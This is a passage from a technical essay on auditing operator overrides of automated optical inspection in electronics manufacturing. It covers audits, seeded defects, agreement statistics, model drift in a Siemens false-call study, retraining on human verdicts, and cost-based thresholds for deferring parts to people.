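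### Auditing cleared flags

Someone would have to re-inspect cleared components to fill the gap in the Bitron records. If an engineer had drawn 600 of the 27,093 at random and found no defect, the defect rate among the cleared components could still be as high as 0.5% at 95% confidence, by the 3 ÷ n rule. That would be about 135 components, as shown in the third row of the table.

An audit that finds no defects in 600 cleared parts does not prove that the operator was careful, because the result is also consistent with releasing a third of the real defects. Real defects were so rare among the flagged parts that a tiny share of the cleared parts can be a large share of the defects. To show that the operator confirmed at least 90% of the real defects, the audit would have to show that no more than about 30 were released, which requires checking about 2,700 cleared parts without finding a defect.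 At $5 per check, that would cost about $13,500.

The same 600 checks are more useful when flags are right more often. In the running example, the careful checker releases about 4.75 defective parts among 200 cleared ones, so an audit of 600 would find about 14. That is enough to estimate roughly what share of cleared parts are defective, though the true share could still be between about 1.4% and 3.9%.

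These calculations assume that the auditor makes no mistakes. If the auditor catches only 80% of the defective parts, a clean audit of 600 parts allows about 169 escapes instead of 135. When defects are rare, false rejections distort the audit more than missed defects do. An auditor who wrongly rejects one good part in 200 would report three escapes in a sample of 600 perfect parts. Each apparent escape therefore needs a second test with a different method, such as a measurement or an X-ray, before anyone blames the operator.

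The auditor also shouldn't know what the operator decided. If the audit tray held only cleared parts, the auditor would know the decision, so the tray should include some rejected parts. A computer should choose the cleared parts after the operator has decided and before the parts leave the plant, so that the operator can't take more care over the ones that will be checked.

A plant can spend its checks where it expects escapes, for instance on components with a history of real defects. It must then weight the results. If engineers audit 300 of 1,000 clearances on a risky component and find six defective parts, they should estimate 20 escapes there. If they audit another 300 of 20,000 clearances on safe components and find one, that single part stands for about 67. Adding the raw counts would suggest that nearly all the escapes came from the risky component, when most probably came from the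 safe ones. (A count of one is very uncertain, so a plant in this position should audit more of the safe components before acting.)

### Parts that the system passed

An audit of cleared flags measures the checker's misses. To measure the system's misses, somebody has to inspect parts that it didn't flag.

Such checks are part of the daily routine at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya, 2023) describes software that looks for scratches and dust in microscope images of silicon sensors. A person reviews the images the software flags and 10% of those it classifies as normal. The reviewer can accept or reject each suspected fault, or mark one the software missed. Grönroos and colleagues explain that reviewers who saw only flagged images would tend to approve every one as faulty.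 About 62% of the flagged images did show a fault, so the danger was automation bias rather than the cry-wolf effect.

In a test on 5,030 images from 15 sensors, the software missed 12 of about 470 faulty images, or 2.5%. Ten of the 12 showed light scratches or small dust particles, and two showed a new kind of fault. The researchers found all 12 because people had labelled every image. A 10% sample of the images that the software passed would have contained one or two of them on average, with a 28% chance of containing none. The routine sample can reveal a sudden failure of the software, but measuring a miss rate this low would take many sensors.

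The difficulty is greater in the running example, where only 2.5 of 9,753 passed parts are defective. If engineers inspected 600 passed parts and found no defects, up to 49 of the 9,753 could still be defective. Since the system flagged 47.5 defects, its detection rate could be anywhere from 49% to 100%.

In *Routine Assessment of a Binary Measurement System*, Danila, Steiner and MacKay address this problem for any machine that passes or fails parts. A random sample of production may contain no defective parts, and then it can't show how often the machine passes them. They recommend sampling separately from parts that previously passed and parts that previously failed, since the second group contains far more defects. The plant already knows the overall pass rate from its log, and using it makes the estimates more precise.

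In one of their examples, a human inspector is the definitive standard for a camera that inspects blank credit cards. That standard would not work at a manual inspection station, where the plant also wants to measure the human inspector's errors.

### Seeded defects

A quicker way to measure misses is to seed the line with parts that have known defects. A seeded part that the camera does not flag is a miss by the system, and one that the camera flags but the operator clears is a miss by the operator. Suppose engineers seed 60 defective boards, the camera flags 57 and the operator confirms 48 of those. The camera caught 95% of the defective boards, and the operator caught 84% of the ones it flagged.

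Sixty seeds still give only a rough estimate, and the operator's true rate could lie between about 73% and 91%. But engineers would have to inspect about 12,000 parts to find 60 defective ones by random sampling in the running example.

The result of a seeded test depends on which defects the engineers choose. *Assessment of binary inspection with a hybrid measurand* (2012) considers inspecting laptop screens for scratches. A screen either has a scratch or doesn't, but scratches vary in size, so the chance of missing one varies too. Suppose an operator catches all of 20 large solder bridges and 10 of 20 faint cracks, for an average of 75%. If four-fifths of the defects on the line are faint cracks and the rest are large solder bridges, the operator will catch only 60% of them. Engineers tend to have mostly obvious defects on hand, because those are the ones people found. Seeds should therefore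 include parts that got past the station and were later returned.

Seeding also raises the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people catch a larger share of targets when targets are less rare. On the Bitron line, perhaps one flag in 100 was real, so adding one seeded defect per 100 flags would double the number of defects the operator sees. The measured rate would be somewhat higher than the operator's usual one. The increase is useful if the plant keeps seeding, but the measurement is misleading if it seeds for a week and then stops.

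Stored images are easier to seed than real boards and can't be shipped by mistake, but they work only where operators judge from the screen. An operator who picks up the board and finds no crack will rightly clear the flag, and the test will record a miss. If the seeds are real boards, the station needs a reliable way to remove each one afterwards, because a forgotten board could be shipped. Operators should know that seeds are used but not when they will appear, and engineers should replace the seeds before anyone learns to recognize them.

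### Second opinions and agreement

When no definitive test exists, a plant can ask a second person to judge the same flags without seeing the first verdict. The results are easy to misread, because two people who clear nearly every flag will agree on most of them even if they choose at random. The first operator at Bitron cleared 98.5% of flags, and two operators clearing flags at random at that rate would agree on 97% of them.

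Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The two random operators would score 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. However, kappa also depends on how common real defects are among the flags. Suppose two checkers each confirm 90% of real defects and 2% of false flags, and make their mistakes independently. When 19% of flags are real, they agree on 93% of flags and their kappa is 0.78. When 1% of flags are real, they agree on 96% and their kappa is 0.27. On many rating scales, the first score would count as good and the second as poor, although the checkers are equally accurate in both cases. A plant that improved its production process could see kappa fall and send its checkers for training they don't need.

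Repeated checks can sometimes reveal error rates even without a definitive test. The method that Danila and colleagues describe needs at least three checks of each part because there are three unknowns: the share of defective parts and the two error rates. Two checks of a part can end with zero, one or two passes, and since the shares of parts with each result add up to 100%, they provide only two independent numbers, whereas three checks provide three. If errors are rare and independent, most good parts will pass every time and most defective ones will fail nearly every time, so the results separate the two groups.

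The weak point is the assumption that repeated checks are independent and equally error-prone for every part. Danila, Steiner and MacKay (2012), in a later paper, *Assessing a Binary Measurement System with Varying Misclassification Rates*, acknowledge that this assumption has been widely criticized and propose a model in which error rates vary from part to part. Severn, Steiner and MacKay, in *Assessing a binary measurement system*, also allow each part its own error rate. Their plan starts from the plant's existing records of recent inspections and then measures a sample of failed parts several more times.

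No such model can find a defect that every checker misses. Suppose 1,000 flags include 150 obvious defects and 40 hairline cracks too fine to see at the station. Three checkers all confirm the 150 and clear the 40. The model will estimate that 15% of flags are real and that the checkers catch all of them, when they catch only 79%. *Measurement system analysis for binary tests*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, states that errors in pass-or-fail judgements have a random part and a systematic part, and that only the random part can be estimated without a definitive standard.

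Blind second checks are a good way to find inconsistent operators and unclear specifications. If two experienced people disagree about a fifth of the scratches on a housing, the plant should probably review its scratch standard before reviewing either person's work.

### What comes back

Later tests and customer returns reveal some of the defects that got past the station. For each returned board, the log shows whether the camera missed the faulty component or flagged it and an operator cleared the flag. In the running example, about two-thirds of the escaped defects should come from cleared flags and one-third from parts that the camera passed. A plant that found the reverse proportions among a few dozen returns would have reason to examine the camera first.

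Returns over-represent defects that cause early failures. Suppose the camera mostly misses absent components, which stop a product working on the first day, while operators mostly release boards with faint cracks, which take two years to cause a failure. In the first year, nearly all returns will be traced to defects the camera missed. Some boards also come back with damage from transit or use, which neither the camera nor the operator could have caught.

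### Patterns in the log

Audits and seeds cost money, and a breakdown of the log by component can indicate where to use them. Gaffet, Barbosa Roa and colleagues report in *A Hierarchical XGBoost Early Detection Method for Quality and Productivity Improvement* that almost 30% of the flags in the Bitron data came from a single component, BC1, out of about 129 on each board. Their counts imply that the machine flagged BC1 on roughly 60% of boards. Since operators rejected only 412 components of all kinds, they must have cleared more than nine in ten of the BC1 flags.

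A wrong limit for BC1 or a shiny surface that causes camera errors would produce this pattern. A real shift in how the line placed or soldered BC1 could also produce it, if operators had grown used to seeing the shift and stopped rejecting it. Measuring 30 flagged BC1 components against the drawing would do much to show which explanation is right. The period is also only nine days, so one reel of unusual components might account for much of the pattern.

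The type and number of flags also predicted what operators did. Taco and colleagues trained models to predict the first operator's verdicts and scored them from 0 to 1 on how well they found the rejected components without naming too many others. A model given only the component and the type and number of flags scored 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a model given only the solder paste measurements. Gaffet and colleagues likewise found that operators were more likely to reject a component with several flagged pins.

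The pattern could mean that operators were judging by the machine's list of faults instead of the joint in front of them. It could also arise because a component with five flagged pins is more likely to be bad. The paste measurements date from before the oven melted the solder, so they may be a poor guide to the finished joint. The pattern was also less stable than it first appeared, since the better model's score fell to 0.48 on new data. An audit of the components that operators cleared with only one flagged pin would show whether they were dismissing those flags too easily.

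Gaffet and colleagues' list of fields for the Bitron inspection includes the panel, machine, component and pin, but not the operator or the decision time. A plant therefore needs its own log to find patterns by operator or decision time.

Differences between shifts or months often have causes other than the checkers. Pfab and Rothering plotted the measurements behind one type of inspection and found clusters that appeared only in certain periods, so flags from different months may concern different-looking joints. At CERN, changes in lighting altered the colour of the images from one scan to the next. In the running example, if an ageing lamp doubles the number of flags and all the extra ones are false, the same careful checker will clear 90% of flags instead of 81%. If the number of flags per 1,000 parts jumps along with the clearances, the camera or the product has probably changed. If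 it stays level while clearances rise, both the checkers and the defect rate deserve a closer look.

Comparisons between people need even more care because each person may get a different mix of flags. In the earlier example, 60% of solder bridge flags and 1% of misread character flags are real. If one checker gets 100 bridge flags and 900 character flags, and an equally careful checker gets 500 of each, the first will clear 92% of flags and the second 71%. A manager who saw only those totals might praise one checker and retrain the other, and which one would depend on what the manager believed about false flags.

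Chance adds to the difference. A checker who clears 81% of flags on average will clear anywhere from about 76% to 87% of a particular 200. Comparing people on the same type of flag removes part of the problem, and sending boards to stations at random removes most of it, since everyone then gets the same mixture over time. A large difference that remains must come from the checkers or their stations. That difference doesn't show who is right, because a person who confirms more flags may be catching more defects or scrapping more good parts. Seeded boards can show which, and the reason codes may help explain how the two people's standards differ.

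A fast decision does not prove that an operator skipped the check, because an experienced operator can recognize recurring glare in a second or two. Some operators also examine the board before opening the record, so the log records only the time taken to press the button. Long times are ambiguous too, since the operator may have been called away. Times that hardly vary are more informative. An operator who is looking will usually spend longer on a faint crack than on a reflection, so similar times for both suggest that the operator is only pressing the button.

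To test whether speed matters, engineers could re-inspect parts from 300 fast clearances and 300 slow ones for the same type of flag. If they found 12 defective parts among the fast clearances and three among the slow ones, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference, and the plant should find out why people were hurrying. If the slow clearances contained more defective parts, that could mean that difficult parts take longer, and a rule against quick decisions would delay the line without catching more defects.

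## When the log justifies changing the system

Suppose a month of records shows that operators cleared 990 of 1,000 flags for misread characters. An engineer might propose letting the software clear such flags itself, arguing that the operators were right to clear them and that future flags will resemble past ones.

### What the argument needs

The log can be used to estimate how often people clear a given type of flag. If they cleared 990 out of 1,000, the 95% interval for the clearance rate is about 98.2% to 99.5%.

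A blind audit is needed to show that the operators were right to clear the parts. If engineers re-inspect 300 of the 990 cleared parts and find them all good, up to 1% of the 990 could still be defective. That would be about ten more defects, as many as the operators confirmed.

Even if every clearance in the log was correct, the change might not be justified. When 1% of flags are real, clearing them all without checking saves no money at the prices given earlier, so the software would have to pick out the flags that are safe to clear.

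It is hard to tell from a summary of past flags whether a rule will work on future ones. Engineers have to build the rule on earlier records and test it on later ones.

### A test on 132 days of production

Pfab and Rothering ran such a test at Siemens. *Data of automated optical inspection of surface-mounted technology electronic production* (Pfab, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the records cover 132 days of circuit boards that an AOI machine had sent to manual inspection. They include the machine's measurements and the verdict from manual inspection. About 99% of the flags were false calls, and the targets were to clear at least 40% of these while letting through no more than 1% of the real defects.

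The researchers put the records in time order and built their models on the first half. They split this half at random, as is common practice, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. They divided the second half into five equal, consecutive slices to see how the models would have performed in production.

They trained several kinds of model ten times each. The two that met both targets on average in the random test were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. One was balanced to give the rare defects more weight.

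| Test data | Balanced forest: defects let through | Balanced forest: false calls cleared | Ordinary forest: defects let through | Ordinary forest: false calls cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random test | 0.8% | 79.7% | 1.0% | 89.7% |
| Slice 1 | 7.3% | 67.5% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Slice 2 | 5.3% | 48.7% | 14.6% | 52.4% |
| Slice 3 | 8.6% | 65.3% | 15.0% | 65.4% |
| Slice 4 | 9.4% | 78.0% | 10.9% | 76.0% |
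| Slice 5 | 9.3% | 41.5% | 11.0% | 39.7% |

Both models missed the 1% target in every later slice, although they still removed about 40 to 78% of the manual checks. Pfab and Rothering conclude that deploying the models would have been a failure.

Problems were already visible in the random test, where the published averages imply that only about five of the ten balanced forests and seven of the ten ordinary ones met the slip target.

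Whether these models would have lost money depends on the cost of an escape, a defect the model lets through. Among 10,000 flags, 100 of them real, the balanced forest at the first slice's rates would save about $33,400 in checks and let through about seven defects. At $500 each, those would cost about $3,650. The break-even cost of an escape ranges from about $2,200 to $4,600 across the five slices. The Siemens targets suit much more expensive escapes, since a model exactly at both limits would save nearly $20,000 in checks for each defect it let through.

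These slip rates also include only defects that operators confirmed. If an operator wrongly cleared a defective joint, it is recorded as a false call, and a model that also clears it is scored as correct.

### Drift and thresholds

Drift is a change over time in a model's input data or in the correct labels for that data. A random split hides drift because the training and test sets contain flags from the same weeks. In the Siemens data, a model could learn a short-lived cluster of measurements during training and be tested on the same cluster, which might never appear in production.

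*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of change, each with a factory equivalent. If engineers tighten a limit, some measurements that used to pass should now fail. A new supplier's taller capacitors change the measurements but not the rule for judging them. A bad reel of components raises the share of flags that mark real defects. Dust on the lens changes the image without changing the board, and the paper treats adapting a model to such corrupted data as an error.

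The way Pfab and Rothering set their thresholds probably made the Siemens results less stable. They divided the training records into five parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other four and found the threshold that cleared the most false calls within the 1% slip limit. They then used the average of the five thresholds.

Averaging the thresholds can let a real defect through, as an invented example shows. Suppose the software clears every flag that scores below the threshold, and the lowest-scoring real defects in the five parts score 0.02, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.15. If each part has fewer than 100 defects, a 1% limit allows no slips, so these scores become the five thresholds. Their average is 0.10, so the software would clear the defect that scored 0.02. Using the lowest threshold would be safer but would clear fewer false calls.

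Another of their models, XGBoost, separated false calls from defects better. With a threshold chosen in hindsight, it could have cleared about 92% of false calls within the slip limit. With the threshold set in advance, it cleared about 60% on average, varying widely between runs, and let through 1.5% of the defects. A supplier who quotes the 92% figure is promising a result the plant can't reproduce, because nobody knows in advance the best threshold for next month's boards.

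### Monitoring after people stop checking

Pfab and Rothering point out that monitoring such a model requires the human verdicts it is meant to make unnecessary. They suggest random sampling as a simple remedy and leave better methods to future research.

Random sampling is slow to find defects when they are rare. In the example of 10,000 flags, the balanced forest clears about 6,700, including seven defects. Having a person check one in 20 of the cleared flags would take about 335 checks and cost nearly $1,700, with only a 31% chance of finding any of the seven.

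A trial run before the change is much more informative. The model records which flags it would clear while people continue to check them all. If 10,000 flags included 100 real defects, the plant would find that the model would have cleared about seven that operators confirmed, instead of the one the plant had expected. The trial requires no extra checks, but it has to last long enough to include new batches and suppliers, and it can't show what will change later.

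Some warning signs are visible without any verdicts. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends investigating any sudden change in a model's flag rate. In that industry, yarn lots and dye batches keep changing what normal looks like. At Siemens, the balanced forest cleared 80% of flags in the random test but 67% in the first slice, a drop that would have been visible immediately. In the fourth slice its clearance rate was back at 78%, but it let through 9.4% of the defects, its worst result. A normal clearance rate is therefore weak evidence that a model still works.

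### Choosing what to change

Automatic clearing is only one possible response to a pile of cleared flags.

| Change | Log evidence that supports it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the lighting or fixture | The same mark appears in the same place on many boards, or flags jump at one station | New lighting alters every image, so old thresholds no longer fit |
| Correct the specification | The machine's limit differs from the current drawing, or reviewers keep granting the same concession | Engineers widen a limit to match habit, and parts stop working |
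| Move the threshold | Many flags lie just past the limit, and re-measurement finds those parts good | Real borderline defects pass as well |
| Retrain the model | Audited verdicts show repeated errors on a new product or material | The model learns the checkers' mistakes |
| Suppress one flag type for a limited time | The cause is known, and enough flagged parts proved good on re-inspection | A new defect produces the same flag |
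| Clear automatically, with a random sample for people | Slips stay within the limit in a time-ordered trial | Drift raises the slip rate, and the sample is too small to reveal it |

When the fault lies in the station, engineers should usually repair it first, because that removes false flags without making the system more tolerant. Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology’s Growing Role In Reducing False Defects* lists fixtures, materials and inspection settings among the sources of false failures in chip testing. If engineers retrain a model on images with glare instead of moving the lamp, the model may learn to ignore bright patches, including those caused by a real solder fault.

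Corrected limits can also remove many false flags, as Bosch's acceptance rules for injector needles did. At the Northern Irish plant, a proof of concept that adjusted the tolerances removed 18% of false calls while still flagging every known defect. The Siemens models removed far more, but an engineer can check a tolerance against the drawing.

Override logs can show that a threshold is too strict but hardly ever that it is too lenient, because they contain verdicts on flagged parts and almost none on parts that the system passed. A plant that adjusts its system only from cleared flags will make it more permissive every time. The plant also needs data from customer returns and audits of passed parts, which can show when to tighten the threshold.

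Suppression needs an end date because one week of missed defects can cost more than suppression saves in months. Suppose a flag type produces 200 flags a week, all false, and hiding them from operators saves $1,000 a week. If a new fault starts producing 100 defective parts a week that only this flag type would catch, each week of missed defects costs $50,000, nearly a year's savings.

The machine should therefore keep counting the flags it no longer shows. In a five-day week, the count would rise from about 40 a day to 60, and an engineer could notice within a day or two. Before renewing the suppression each quarter, the plant could re-inspect 300 flagged parts for $1,500. The suppression saves about $13,000 a quarter.

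### Retraining on people's verdicts

Cleared flags could be used as training data without extra labeling, since each comes with an image and a human verdict. Occasional random mistakes in these verdicts do limited harm. If operators confirm nine in ten solder bridges and clear the tenth by accident, the model still trains mostly on bridges labeled as defects.

Mistakes that most operators share are much more harmful, because the model learns them and a test against the same people's verdicts can't reveal them. The earlier example had 150 obvious defects and 40 hairline cracks, and every checker cleared the cracks. The model would seem to let through no defects, but it would actually let through 40 of 190, or 21%. Once the software clears these flags automatically, no operator can notice a crack. If those clearances then enter the next training set as "good", the mistake becomes even harder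 to remove.

Better training methods can reduce the damage from wrong labels. In *Defect Detection in Printed Circuit Boards Using Semi-Supervised Learning*, a model trained on both labelled and unlabelled images handled incorrect labels better than one trained only on labelled images. But if every label for a kind of crack is wrong, the plant still needs an outside check to discover the error.

In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) studied a detector that learns from each clearance immediately. It stores features of small patches from images of good parts and flags anything that differs too much from them. When a reviewer clears a false flag, the detector adds patches from that image to its store. The researchers tested it on public images of 15 kinds of object and material.

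When the detectors started from only ten good images per kind, the corrections significantly improved 12 of the 15 and closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector trained on the full set. These results are an upper limit because the researchers used the known answers to simulate a reviewer who was never wrong.

Clearing one defective part by mistake could do great harm at this early stage. A store built from ten images held 78 patches, and that one mistake could add as many as 784 more. Abbas and colleagues reduced unhelpful additions with a filter that admits only patches unlike those already stored. The filter would probably not keep out patches from a wrongly cleared defect, since they are also unlike the stored ones.

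With a fully trained detector and no filter, corrections made some results worse. On new images of a wire grid, the chance that a random defective image scored higher than a random good one fell from 87% to 82%. Performance on the images available for correction still rose, so an engineer watching only those would have thought the system was improving. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring with images that nobody has used for corrections. In a separate test on toothbrush images, reporting missed defects to the detector did not improve it, so the benefit of corrections came entirely from teaching it to accept more.

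*From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an inspection tool in initial use at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The AI marks suspicious areas, which inspectors can accept, reject or redraw. Inspectors also make the final decision on each part, and their finished inspections become data for retraining.

To find bad training labels, researchers on the same project ran 19 different detectors on training images labelled "good" and selected for expert review those that at least six detectors flagged. A plant could use the same method to choose which clearances to audit. It should add some at random, because detectors can all miss the same defects.

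Before replacing a model, the plant can run the new version on a small share of flags and restore the old one if results get worse. Sadeghian and colleagues compared such a policy with simpler retraining on 13 data streams, mostly from outside manufacturing, and found no significant difference in ranking between their policy and any other. But when retraining required few resources, dropping the trial stage improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams.

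Those tests counted every error equally, and the correct labels eventually became available. A factory has more reason to keep the trial stage if an escape costs 100 times as much as a false flag and cleared parts leave without another check.

### Passing uncertain parts to people

Software can clear obvious false calls, reject obvious defects and send the rest to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) notes that practical guidance on setting the two limits between these groups is still lacking.

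If the software's probabilities are calibrated, both limits follow from the costs. Let p be the chance that a flagged part is defective. At the earlier prices, clearing the part costs $500p on average, rejecting it costs $50(1 − p), and a perfect check costs $5. Checking costs the least when p is between 1% and 90%, so a person should look at parts in that range.

Checkers make mistakes, which narrows the range in which a check is worthwhile. If the checker misses 10% of defects and rejects 2% of good parts, a check costs 5 + 50p + (1 − p) on average, and the limits become about 1.3% and 44%. Above 44%, scrapping the part unchecked is cheaper than risking that the checker releases it. But a checker who knew the odds would reject parts on weaker evidence, which could justify a higher upper limit.

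Cautious limits can leave the software with few decisions to make. The surface inspection system in *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) acts automatically only when its confidence is at least 90%. In a test outside production, it sent about 88% of samples to a person, including the two it had misclassified. It made no mistakes on the 33 samples it handled automatically, but with so few, the true error rate for automatic decisions could be as high as about 9%.

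Deferral also depends on the earlier stages of inspection. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues designed a system to inspect printed markings on Philips shavers. An anomaly detector first accepts every unit that scores below its threshold. Only flagged units go on to the classifier that measures uncertainty, so a person never sees a defect that the detector misses. The classifier correctly identified the defect type in 20 of 24 test images, and the team had not yet tested the whole system on the production line.

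Reports from working production lines are more favourable, but they come mostly from suppliers. In the trade publication Evertiq, a supplier describes software that clears only high-confidence false calls and says a European customer reported up to 60% less manual verification.

Siemens' *Using AOI false call reduction software increases first pass yield* describes the company's own product on four lines at its plant in Rastatt, Germany. The AOI machines had passed 60% of boards, and 97.5% of their flags were false. The software learned from operators' verdicts and raised the share of boards passed by 42%, presumably to about 85%. If it let no real defects through, it removed about 65% of the false flags. Siemens says the AI is consistently more accurate than the operators, but it doesn't report how many real defects the software missed, and the claim can't be proved from the operators' own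 verdicts.

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a factory making kitchen-appliance panels, where operators looked at the component 82% less often when they worked with an AI-equipped robot cell. This probably made their work less tiring, but it could also mean that they had stopped checking the AI. Only a count of missed defects would show whether that did any harm.

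### The case for keeping every human check

A plant could reasonably keep having a person review every flag. People can recognize a defect that the model has never seen, and their verdicts show how the system's performance changes. The Siemens test shows how badly a model can do within weeks of passing a standard test, and a plant that has stopped checking might not find out for months.

At the prices given earlier, checking every flag saves much more than it costs in the running example and roughly breaks even when 99% of flags are false. At that break-even point, the checks may not be worthwhile for a cheap consumer product, but they are well worth the cost for a pacemaker, whose failure could injure a patient.

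The checks also take time and attention. Tobias Morlock, who heads process and technology at Rastatt, describes operators tiring of false alarms and becoming more likely to approve a faulty board. Removing false flags could therefore help operators catch more of the remaining defects. At the first slice's rates, the balanced forest would raise the share of real defects among the flags that reach operators from 1% to 2.8%. If operators had caught 80% of defects before, they would have to catch more than 86% of the defects they still saw to make up for those the model let through. The experiments on rare targets make some improvement likely, but no factory study has shown one of that size.
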